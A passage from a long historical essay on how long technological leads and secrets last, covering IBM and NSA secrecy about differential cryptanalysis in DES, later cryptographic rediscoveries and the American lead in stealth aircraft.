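| 000 and 001 | 101 and 010 | 111 |
| 010 and 011 | 001 and 110 | 111 |
| 100 and 101 | 111 and 100 | 011 |
| 110 and 111 | 000 and 011 | 011 |

Suppose the first key is 110, and the attacker has the messages 000 and 001 encrypted. The S-box receives 110 and 111 and outputs 000 and 011. The second key flips the same bits in both outputs, so the attacker still sees a difference of 011. Only the last two rows of the table give that difference, so the first key must begin with 1. The attacker then compares the encryptions of 000 and 100 and finds a difference of 001. Among inputs that differ only in the first bit, only the pair 010 and 110 gives that result, so the first key is one of those two. Since it begins with 1, it must be 110.

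A real cipher has many rounds, and the attacker sees only the output of the last one, so he has to predict how a difference will travel through the middle rounds. An uneven S-box makes this easier. In the toy table, an input difference of 001 becomes 111 half the time. If the next round also produces the predicted difference half the time, a quarter of all pairs follow the predicted path through both rounds. The attacker has many pairs encrypted until some follow the whole path, and those pairs reveal bits of the key. Every extra S-box on the path makes such pairs rarer.

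### What IBM knew in 1974

Don Coppersmith, a mathematician who helped design the S-boxes, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team set rules for the S-boxes to defeat it. For any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference, so each S-box on a path would behave as predicted at most a quarter of the time. Other rules made differences spread, so that nearly every path had to cross an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round.

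One kind of path escaped that limit. It crossed three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The team added a special rule for it and arranged the S-boxes to make the attacker's best chance as small as possible:

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

When the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir attacked DES some fifteen years later, they used this same path. They had found a way around the first and last rounds, so a pair had to follow the path for only 12 rounds, passing the three S-boxes six times. The chance of that is 1/234 to the sixth power, or about one in 164 trillion, and Biham and Shamir estimated they would need about 160 trillion chosen messages. This is fewer than the number of possible keys, but an attacker can try keys on his own computers, whereas the machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt the messages. Coppersmith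 reasonably calls the attack infeasible.

IBM cannot have added the design rules for the S-boxes after differential cryptanalysis became public, because the S-boxes had been public since 1975, and a Stanford group that included Martin Hellman had worked out several of the rules from the tables by 1976. This supports Don Coppersmith's 1994 account, even though he had an interest in showing that his IBM team had been clever and could easily claim foresight by then.

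IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided that explaining the design rules would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and would weaken the American advantage in cryptography. Bert den Boer used some of the attack's ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, and Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. After IBM and the NSA had kept the method out of print for about 16 years, Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after.

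### The NSA's part in DES

The National Bureau of Standards, which wanted one cipher for the whole government, asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. The NSA's own history of the period, now partly declassified, gives the fullest account of what followed. The agency gave Walter Tuchman, the head of IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with him on the design. It helped strengthen the S-boxes and tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56.

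NSA officials disagreed about whether to help with DES. Those who read foreign messages worried that Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would adopt a good public cipher. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American telephone calls on a large scale, which was a reason to protect American communications better. Some hoped that one successful standard would drive out competing ciphers, so the NSA would have fewer to deal with. They also asked whether DES could resist everything except a massive search through the keys and still leave an opening for someone with very expensive equipment.

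The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had helped only "indirectly" with the S-boxes, and "did not tamper with the design". The finding on tampering has held up, but the NSA's help with the S-boxes sounds much more direct in the agency's own account.

Nobody has documented who discovered differential cryptanalysis first. Coppersmith does not say how IBM learned of it or whether the NSA already knew. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the bureau's successor, reports that Tuchman told a workshop he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. According to the Senate committee's report, when people at a 1977 workshop complained that IBM had not shared all its design rules, the company replied that the NSA's tests of the cipher had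 found something sensitive and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this publicly. The NSA probably knew of the attack, but this is an inference from two remarks, neither of which mentions it.

The suspicion that the NSA had built a trap door into DES, a hidden weakness that only it could use, rested on secrecy rather than evidence. David Kahn, the leading outside historian of codebreaking, supported it in 1976. After about 25 years of public study, nobody had found a trap door. But the critics were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that could find a DES key in an average of 4.5 days. Accounts of its cost range from $130,000 to $220,000.

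### Other rediscoveries

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997.

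Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public keys and a method of agreeing on a key in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the prime-number method now called RSA in 1977. The NSA already had this method, and its history dates the secret discovery five years earlier, which roughly matches when Clifford Cocks made it. NSA staff had reviewed Rivest's application for a government grant, but the wording was so general that they did not foresee the discovery and returned the application without comment.

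The agencies seem to have gained little from those years of secrecy. In a 1981 history of communications security, since released by the Department of Defense, an NSA writer objected that public-key cryptography (PKC) required long keys and complex arithmetic, and that a receiver could not be sure who had sent a message. He concluded that the agency was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". The NSA later used the technique in its secure telephones.

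Hash functions turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Someone who can find two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, may be able to swap one for the other unnoticed. The NSA designed a standard hash function called SHA, which the government published in 1993. In 1995 the government replaced it with a version that had one small extra step, saying only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux showed how to find collisions in the original much faster than by brute force, and their attack did not work on the revised version. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES* (2004), dates the public discovery to 1999.

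Mitsuru Matsui in Japan developed linear cryptanalysis in the early 1990s. The attack looks for linear equations relating input, output and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time. The attacker does not have to choose the messages and can use any that the target happens to encrypt. IBM's team had made sure that nobody could predict any one of an S-box's four output bits well with a linear equation but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, had set no such rule for combinations of those bits. DES resisted the attack fairly well anyway. In 1974 the NSA either did not know about linear cryptanalysis or knew and did not pass it on.

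In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spying software that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. It posed as a Microsoft update using a forged digital signature, which required a collision in MD5, an older hash function. The Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens worked out that the forgers had used an unpublished collision method. But he and two colleagues had published a different method for producing the same kind of collision in 2007, so Flame's makers probably had no real lead.

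| Method | In secret | In public | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public keys | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| Prime-number method (RSA) | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 16 or more |
| Linear cryptanalysis | unknown | 1993 | none shown |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1995 or earlier | 1998 | 3 or more |
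| Flame's type of MD5 collision | by 2012 | 2007 | none |

### Did the lead shrink?

Schneier thought the NSA's lead over academic cryptographers had shrunk. He put it at two decades in the 1970s, because academics took about that long to understand that the agency's changes had made DES stronger. By 2004 he guessed that the lead might be only a couple of years, noting that academics had just published weaknesses in the revised SHA that he believed the NSA had not known about.

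The table supports him less clearly than one might expect. For attacks alone, the gap falls from 16 years to three. But outside researchers rediscovered the three public-key methods within two to six years, and the secret work on those methods dates from the same period as DES, so the long gap for differential cryptanalysis may have been unusual for its time. The table also includes only methods that somebody has rediscovered or revealed. If the NSA found an attack in 1995 that no outsider has found since, its lead on that method is already more than 30 years.

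The growing number of people working in public is better evidence that the lead shrank. When the government asked for a cipher in 1974, IBM sent the only serious candidate, and hardly anyone outside the NSA could evaluate it. In 1982 open cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. When NIST sought a replacement for DES in 1997, it got 15 qualifying designs from ten countries, and it chose a Belgian one. The NSA's average lead seems very likely to have fallen as this field grew, though nobody can say by how much.

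DES helped the field grow. NIST credits it with giving outsiders an algorithm to study, and a generation of cryptographers learned by trying to break it. Some began because they wanted to know why the NSA had changed the S-boxes. The government had published the cipher but kept those reasons secret, which gave the public a well-defined problem to work on.

A mathematician needs little else to work on such a problem. The need for uranium and reactors delayed the Soviet bomb, and the need for factories that could make the chips delayed the copies of IBM's computers. Someone looking for a new attack on a cipher needs training, time and a computer, which universities in many countries could supply. The NSA had more mathematicians and could read everything the academics published while keeping its own results secret. But it could not deny them the means of discovery, so it could only try to stop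 them from publishing.

### The attempt to restrain publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that presenting some of the papers without government permission might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but a journalist at *Science* soon found out where he worked. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would defend them.

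The next year the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of two years in prison. It gave the same order to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months.

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA just as Meyer's letter went out. His staff told him he could do nothing, seek a law, or persuade researchers to co-operate voluntarily. The codebreakers who favoured doing nothing argued that any public discussion would prompt other countries to buy better cipher machines. Inman first sought a law. The NSA's draft would have created a board able to restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but Congress never seriously considered it. The Carter administration wanted to loosen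 the Pentagon's control over technology, and recent investigations of the intelligence agencies had left the public suspicious.

Inman then went to Berkeley to talk to hostile professors. For an hour, he recalled, it was "a dialogue of the deaf", until a university official asked the professors to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. The talks that followed produced a system of voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and could refuse any changes the agency requested. Hellman, one of the NSA's sharpest critics, voted for the system. Only Davida opposed it, because he feared it would lead to compulsory controls.

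By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found national security problems in two and resolved them with their authors. The arrangement was arguably a success, since both sides kept to it, but it did little to slow publication. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

The review could not have covered the attacks that later closed the gap, because differential cryptanalysis came from Israel, linear cryptanalysis from Japan and the attack on SHA from France. Even a strict American law would have restrained only Americans, and it might have sent some of the best of them abroad. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis lasted because the few people who knew about it all worked for IBM, which had agreed to keep it secret.

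### Google's withheld circuits in 2026

In March 2026 Google published an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, the type of public-key system that protects Bitcoin. No existing machine is large enough. Google withheld the circuits, the step-by-step designs for the calculation. According to SecurityWeek, Google developed this approach in coordination with the US government and proposed it as a model for others. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that a zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders check the estimate without seeing the circuits.

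Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited bugs in Google's software to produce a proof that claimed a better result than Google's. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them.

The secrecy then lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed 1,192 error-corrected quantum bits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, and about 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, responded, "We should just publish openly" (Ivezic 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). He said the main technique was already visible in his team's October 2025 paper. By announcing a solution but refusing to share it, Google had also drawn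 attention to the problem and shown that it could be solved.

Schrottenloher was an unusually close rival, so two months is probably near the short end of what a secret-keeper should expect. He and two colleagues had already designed a circuit with almost as few quantum bits, though it took about a thousand times as many operations. Google had also announced that better circuits existed and exactly how good they were. IBM and the NSA had hidden the existence of differential cryptanalysis, so nobody outside knew there was an attack to look for.

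## Why the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted

Unlike a codebreaker with a new method, an engineer who learns how to hide an aircraft from radar still has to build the aircraft. The mathematics behind the F-117, the first stealth aircraft, was published in Russian in 1962. The United States put the F-117 into service in 1983, and Russia and China first flew stealth aircraft of their own in 2010 and 2011.

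### Why shape matters more than size

A radar sends out radio waves and detects an aircraft by its echo. Radar cross-section measures the strength of that echo in square metres. An aircraft with a cross-section of ten square metres returns as much as a metal ball whose silhouette has that area. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Each trip weakens them by the square of the distance R, so the strength of the returning echo is proportional to

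cross-section ÷ R⁴

A radar can detect an aircraft only if the echo is strong enough. Its maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, as Aronstein (1996) explains in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*. Halving the range requires a sixteenfold cut in cross-section. The table shows how larger cuts reduce the range of a radar that can detect an ordinary aircraft 200 miles away.

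| Cut in cross-section | New detection range | Who aimed for or reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 112 miles | Soviet refits that the CIA expected in the 1980s |
| 100 times | 63 miles | Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane |
| 1,000 times | 36 miles | Lockheed's D-21 drone |
| 10,000 times | 20 miles | The American stealth programme |

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force set the last of these goals in 1974. The historian Peter Westwick points out in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that an aircraft that met it by shrinking would be the size of a gnat. Meeting the goal would open wide gaps in a chain of overlapping radars, because a radar with a tenth of its former range covers only a hundredth of the area.

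Coatings that absorb radar waves could not reach that goal alone. A coating that soaked up 90% of the energy would cut the cross-section ten times and still leave the radar with 56% of its range. Shape can do far more. The cross-section of a flat metal panel of area A that squarely faces a radar of wavelength λ is

4πA² ÷ λ²

A flat panel one metre square that directly faces a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength has a radar cross-section of about 14,000 square metres. If the designer tilts the panel, nearly all of the echo goes off in another direction.

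Once the designer has tilted every panel, the strongest remaining echo often comes from the edges, which scatter waves in a less obvious way. An edge sends waves back to the radar mainly when it lies at right angles to the beam. A curved edge almost always has some point at that angle, so a stealth aircraft needs straight edges, swept back and aligned in a few directions. Seen from above, all the edges of the B-2 bomber run in two directions.

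The advantage of straight edges was not obvious to American designers. In 1972 and 1973, McDonnell Douglas engineers designing a quiet attack aircraft for the US Navy advised against straight leading or trailing edges. Their smoothly curved outline would have produced a bright spot on radar from nearly every angle.

### A Soviet theory in print

Physicists can calculate the exact radar echo only for a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinite wedge, and must approximate the rest. One common method, physical optics, treats each point on a surface as if it belonged to an infinite flat plane and adds up the results. This works well for panels but badly near edges, where the surface stops.

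Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the main radar institute of the Soviet Defence Ministry, found a way to repair it. A German physicist had solved the wedge exactly in the 1890s. Ufimtsev worked out how far the physical optics answer for an edge differed from the exact one, and used the difference as a correction:

total echo = physical optics estimate + edge correction

Ufimtsev published the theory in 1962 as an unclassified paper. The Soviet air force neither classified it nor used it, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on American stealth aircraft. The US Air Force, which routinely translated Soviet technical writing, finished a translation of the paper in September 1971 and offered it to American aircraft companies.

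Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, wrote in his memoir that radar specialist Denys Overholser brought him Ufimtsev's paper as the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth. Lockheed's competitor Northrop had found it earlier, since its engineers cited Ufimtsev in reports from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Westwick thinks Northrop made more of the theory than Lockheed did. Ufimtsev later moved to California to teach, according to *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* in The Moscow Times.

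Ufimtsev's paper probably saved the Americans time, but they might have managed without it. Joseph Keller developed a similar theory of how edges scatter waves in the United States during the 1950s. Keller's theory gave infinite answers in some directions where Ufimtsev's did not, but a designer could avoid shapes that produced them. The site 19FortyFive argues that access to powerful computers mattered as much as the theory, which seems right, because designers had to repeat the calculation for every part of an aircraft.

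### Have Blue

In 1974, DARPA asked five companies how small an aircraft's radar cross-section would need to be and whether they could build such an aircraft. It left out Lockheed, which had more experience than most of them, because DARPA's managers did not know about its work on the SR-71 and its predecessor, which was a CIA secret. The CIA gave Lockheed a letter allowing it to disclose a little, and DARPA then let it join on a one-dollar contract, according to DARPA's *Stealth*.

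Lockheed's engineers wrote a computer program, Echo 1, that predicted the radar echo from a proposed shape. It could handle only flat surfaces, so they designed an aircraft made of flat panels, which colleagues called the Hopeless Diamond. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) describes Rich showing a model to a visiting officer at a radar range, where the screen stayed blank until a crow landed on the model.

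In April 1976 Lockheed and Northrop tested full-scale models at an Air Force range in New Mexico. Both models had far smaller radar cross-sections than any earlier design, and Lockheed won narrowly. It built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue, which flew between December 1977 and July 1979. Both crashed, but by then they had shown that the shape could fly and that it was as hard to detect as Lockheed had predicted. The Air Force ordered the F-117 in November 1978. The aircraft first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983.

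### What the Soviet Union lacked

The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) concluded from published Soviet papers that Soviet scientists understood the theory of stealth about as well as Americans did. A Soviet book by Yu. G. Stepanov, *Antiradar Camouflage*, had a section on the American range where Lockheed and Northrop tested their models. Yet the CIA felt certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s.

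The American lead probably lasted partly because the Soviet Union had little interest in stealth. Soviet-made missiles had destroyed many American aircraft over Vietnam and many Israeli ones in 1973, so the Pentagon badly needed a way past Soviet radar. The Soviet Union, which made the missiles, faced no comparable problem. Its officials evidently saw little military value in Ufimtsev's work, since they let him publish it.

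Computing held the Soviets back for a time. Lockheed and Northrop had built their own libraries of radar programs, and the F-117 also needed computers in flight, because its shape made it too unstable for a pilot to control unaided. But in 1985 the CIA estimated that large Soviet computers were seven or eight years behind American ones. By then Soviet designers should have had computers about as good as the ones Lockheed used for Have Blue, so a shortage of computing power explains only the early part of the delay.

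The Soviets found it harder to catch up in materials and manufacturing. Their engineers had been putting absorbent coatings on submarines, aircraft and missile warheads for twenty years, largely by trial and error, and the CIA judged the results well short of the best American work. The CIA expected the Soviets to add coatings to existing bombers and fighters in the 1980s, and the tenfold cut in the table comes from that forecast.

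American factories had trouble with stealth too. The coatings changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and a Lockheed shop-floor manager compared them to living creatures. The four small airspeed probes on the F-117's nose took Lockheed about three years to design because it could not coat their tips. To cover the sensors, it first tried a $500,000 window made of a rare semiconductor, broke one, and settled on a fine steel mesh that blocked radar waves but let infrared and laser light through. The underside panels had to be hexagons so that their edges ran parallel to the wing's. An engineer who had mastered Ufimtsev's equations would still have had to solve all of these problems.

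### What each disclosure gave away

The project started at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. After the 1976 tests the Pentagon made it a special access programme, then revealed the aircraft in stages over about fifteen years.

| Date | What came out | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | American trade magazines report the first studies | That the Pentagon was interested |
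| August 1980 | The defence secretary announces that stealth exists | That it worked and had flown |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the F-117 | That it was in service, and roughly its shape |
| December 1989 | First combat, in Panama | Very little |
| April 1990 | Public display in Nevada | The shape in detail |
| January 1991 | Raids on Baghdad | That it worked against dense air defences |
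| March 1999 | Yugoslav forces shoot one down | That a battery could hit it, and what it was made of |

Westwick notes that Soviet analysts knew of the stealth programme by 1975 from magazines such as *Aviation Week*. They lacked proof that it worked until the defence secretary, Harold Brown, supplied it at a press conference in August 1980. Brown (1980) announced in his *Statement on Stealth Technology* that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept, and that test aircraft had flown, but he refused to say what they looked like.

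Brown said leaks had made denial impossible. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980), the Pentagon had itself briefed more than a hundred members and officials of Congress that spring. Republicans accused the administration of using the secret to win votes. The CIA thought the obvious American interest in stealth had probably led the Soviet Union to step up its research in the early 1980s. Stalin had responded similarly to proof that the atomic bomb worked, although the Soviet response to stealth was much smaller.

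The Air Force worked hard to hide the F-117 itself. For years pilots flew it only at night, often starting an hour after sunset. The Air Force left it out of the 1986 raid on Libya because the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal it. But while the aircraft was still secret, *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, a press article in the CIA's files, reported that there were at least 50 of them, at $40 million to $50 million each. The Air Force later put the figures at 59 aircraft and $42.6 million each.

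The shape of the aircraft stayed secret for longer. A Top Secret American intelligence estimate of Soviet reactions to stealth, written in 1985, took one of its drawings from *Aviation Week*, and Richelson notes that the drawing looked very different from the real aircraft. Published guesses at the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's cross-section, so the highest guess implied a range about 47 times the lowest.

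The F-117's public display in April 1990 ended the secrecy about its shape. Onlookers could see the flat panels, the sharply swept wings, the screens over the engine intakes and the ledge that hid the exhaust from below, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) described these features in print. The display did not reveal what the coatings contained or how workers applied them, and officials would not say which bombs the aircraft carried.

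Rivals had learned little about stealth from Panama, because the F-117s faced no serious air defences there and one of the two bombs fell 325 yards wide. Iraq had a formidable radar network but shot down no F-117s in 1991. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, later put the F-117's hit rate at 41% to 60%, well below the Pentagon's claim of 80%, but the aircraft had still reached their targets. The war showed other governments that stealth was worth paying for.

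### The loss over Serbia

On 24 March 1999, the first night of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, ten F-117s attacked and all came back. Three nights later a Yugoslav battery shot one down near Belgrade with an SA-3, a Soviet missile of 1960s design.

The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later said that he had found the aircraft with an old Soviet early-warning radar and switched on his missile-guidance radar for only a few seconds at a time. This fits the physics, because stealth shaping is designed for radar waves much shorter than any part of the aircraft. It works less well against old early-warning radars, whose waves are one to three metres long, about the size of parts of a tail or wing. These radars are too imprecise to guide a missile, but they can show a crew where to point a more precise radar. A stealth aircraft also becomes much easier to detect while its bomb bay doors are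 open.

The loss gave rivals pieces of the aircraft. Some went to a museum in Belgrade, and officials in the region later said that Chinese agents had bought others from farmers, a plausible but unproven claim. A laboratory could have analysed the coating on a piece of skin, though the coating was by then about twenty years old. As with the Nimonic blades in Rolls-Royce's engines, the analysis would have revealed the ingredients more readily than how they were processed.

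### Gowadia and Su Bin

The two best-known thefts of stealth secrets came long after the F-117. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986, helped design the B-2's propulsion system. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China to help design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to find. He also passed on classified information about the distance at which heat-seeking missiles could lock on to a B-2. China had paid him at least $110,000 by the time the FBI arrested him in October 2005, according to the Justice Department's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison*.

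Gowadia's lawyers said at his trial that he had given China only unclassified information. The jury convicted him on 14 counts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011), and acquitted him on three. It also found that he had tried to sell stealth technology to the Swiss government and to businesses in Israel and Germany, the Washington Times (2011) reported. Prosecutors conceded that the full damage might never be known. The disclosures they proved concerned heat signatures rather than radar, and mostly involved a missile, so they cannot explain much about China's stealth fighters.

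Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, worked with two Chinese military officers who broke into the computers of American defence companies. SC Media dates the scheme from October 2008 to March 2014. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese man sentenced in conspiracy to acquire U.S. military data* (2016) reports that he told the officers which people and files to target, explained why the files mattered and translated them. SOFREP reports that they took files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft and, according to court papers, also handled data on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. Su pleaded guilty, and in July 2016 a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

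China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, flew in January 2011, a little over two years after Su's scheme began. Its designers must have settled the basic shape before Su could have sent them much. The stolen files may have helped with later versions or with China's second stealth fighter, the J-35. The two prosecutions cover only thieves the FBI caught, and earlier thefts may have gone unnoticed.

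### When Russia and China caught up

In the 1980s, some Americans expected a Soviet stealth aircraft soon. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that satellites had photographed a prototype. No such aircraft entered service. According to a 1988 CIA memo, the Soviets probably understood the American programmes well, partly from reading the Western press, and had begun one of their own. One reporter, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40% of the Western press references in Soviet writing on stealth. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 stalled the work, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

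The length of the American lead depends on which aircraft are compared. Russia's Su-57 first flew in 2010, and the Russian air force received the first production model in December 2020. China's J-20 entered service in 2018, according to DARPA.

| American aircraft | In service | Nearest rival | In service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | 1983 | J-20 (first stealth aircraft outside the US) | 2018 | 35 years |
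| F-22 fighter | 2005 | J-20 | 2018 | 13 years |
| F-22 fighter | 2005 | Su-57 | 2020 | 15 years |
| B-2 bomber | 1997 | None known by the end of 2025 | – | 28 years or more |

The figure of 35 years overstates how long a rival needed to match the F-117. The J-20, a supersonic fighter with curved surfaces, is much harder to build than the F-117, and China might have produced a slow, flat-panelled bomber earlier if it had wanted one. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, before any rival had flown a stealth aircraft. The F-22 is a fairer comparison for fighters, although the true radar cross-sections of all these aircraft are secret. Western analysts generally consider the Su-57 the least stealthy of them.

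By outside estimates, China had built hundreds of J-20s by 2026, and it had publicly shown the J-35 in 2024. Russia probably had no more than a few dozen Su-57s. The United States had therefore largely lost its lead over China in fielding stealth fighters, though its fighters may still have been better. It kept its lead in stealth bombers.

### How much of the lead was secrecy?

Secrecy about the programme's existence probably did the least to prolong the American lead. The Soviets had read about the studies by 1975, but only the Pentagon and its contractors knew how well the models had done in April 1976. If a spy had reported those results, the Soviets might have started serious work four or five years earlier. This secrecy can have done little to delay China, whose first stealth aircraft flew thirty years after Brown's announcement.

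The effect of secrecy about design is harder to judge. The J-20 came 35 years after the F-117, and 28 of those years followed the F-117's public display in 1990, when anyone could photograph it. During those 28 years the United States still kept its coating recipes, edge structures, computer programs and manufacturing methods secret. Learning them might have saved a rival years, particularly on coatings, which Soviet engineers were developing by trial and error.

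The competition of 1975 and 1976 is the best evidence that keeping designs secret would have gained little against an equally capable rival. DARPA kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams strictly apart, yet within months both had produced flat-panelled designs with nearly the same radar cross-section. Both teams had the same published theory, good computers, experienced radar physicists and the same test range. McDonnell Douglas also competed, and worked out how small the cross-section had to be, but could not design an aircraft that achieved it. Aronstein reports that the programme manager thought only Lockheed and Northrop were close to being in the running.

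The difficulty and cost of building stealth aircraft seem to explain most of the American lead. Russia had little money for new aircraft in the 1990s, and China's aircraft industry was still learning to build modern conventional fighters. Even the United States cancelled a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy, the A-12, in 1991 after spending heavily on it. The CIA noted in 1984 that several other Western countries had started work on reducing radar cross-sections, but no western European country has since put a stealth combat aircraft of its own design into service. Those countries were American allies and could eventually buy the F-35, however, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

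As a rough guess, secrecy about the aircraft's existence accounts for up to five years of the lead, secrecy about their design for perhaps five to ten, and the difficulty of the work and the rivals' shortage of money for the rest. These causes are hard to separate, because keeping a recipe secret delays rivals more when finding it by experiment is slow.

Better evidence could come from the records of Soviet design bureaus in the 1980s. If their engineers complained that they did not know what to put in a coating, secrecy mattered more than this guess suggests. If they knew what they needed but could not make it or get the money, secrecy mattered less. Measurements of the J-20's radar cross-section before and after the thefts of 2008 to 2014 would show whether the American files removed an obstacle, but China keeps such measurements secret.

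The F-35 can be used to test how hard stealth aircraft are to assemble, without relying on Russian or Chinese archives. Factories in Italy and Japan assemble it with American documents, tools and advisers, so they don't have to work out the process themselves. If they still took years to meet the required standard, the delay would be due to the difficulty of the work rather than to secrecy.

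## How secrecy slows research in the country that keeps it

Secrecy may have lengthened the American lead in stealth aircraft by several years, but it also slows research in the country that keeps it. The one-year delay in the torpedo example was only an illustration of this effect. In 1970 a group of senior American scientists argued from experience that the real effect was large. Economists have since measured part of it by studying inventions that the US Patent Office ordered people to keep secret.

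### The weapons scientists' advice

Late in 1969 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its members included insiders who supported weapons work, such as Edward Teller. The task force concluded that the Pentagon's classification system needed "major surgery" (Defense Science Board, 1970).

The task force thought that tightly controlled information might stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but that nobody should count on more than one year for anything vital. Its range of one to five years is therefore closer to a rule for cautious planning than to an estimate of how long secrets last. The task force supported its view by saying that neither Britain nor China had been long delayed in developing hydrogen bombs. This example is weaker than it sounds, because Britain tested one five years after the United States, and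 China took almost fifteen. IBM and the NSA later kept differential cryptanalysis out of print for far longer than five years.

The task force wanted the Pentagon to leave basic research and most early development unclassified. It thought secrecy was most useful near production, when spending rises and the valuable knowledge lies in detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which companies also guard from competitors. It also favored secrecy for war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in service. It thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90%, partly by setting a time limit of one to five years on most secrets, though the report contains no calculation behind that figure. The aim was to guard the remaining secrets better, since officials could enforce the rules more strictly with less material to protect.

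Soviet engineers' trouble with turbine blades and computer chips suggests that manufacturing knowledge is the most valuable part of a lead, but it is less clear that classification protects that knowledge. The Yerevan memory plant came with its documentation and still produced very little. Secrecy matters less when a rival cannot use the documents, so classification probably helps most against a rival whose industry is strong enough to use what it steals.

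Some members wanted to go much further. They suspected that the United States would gain more than it lost by publishing everything, even if no other country did the same. The task force as a whole thought that neither the public nor officials would accept this.

### Did openness cause the gains?

The task force thought several fields had gained from openness. It said that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research, and that work on peaceful nuclear reactors sped up "remarkably" once the government decided in the mid-1950s to declassify the field. It also doubted that the transistor would have developed as well over the previous twenty years if most of the research had been secret.

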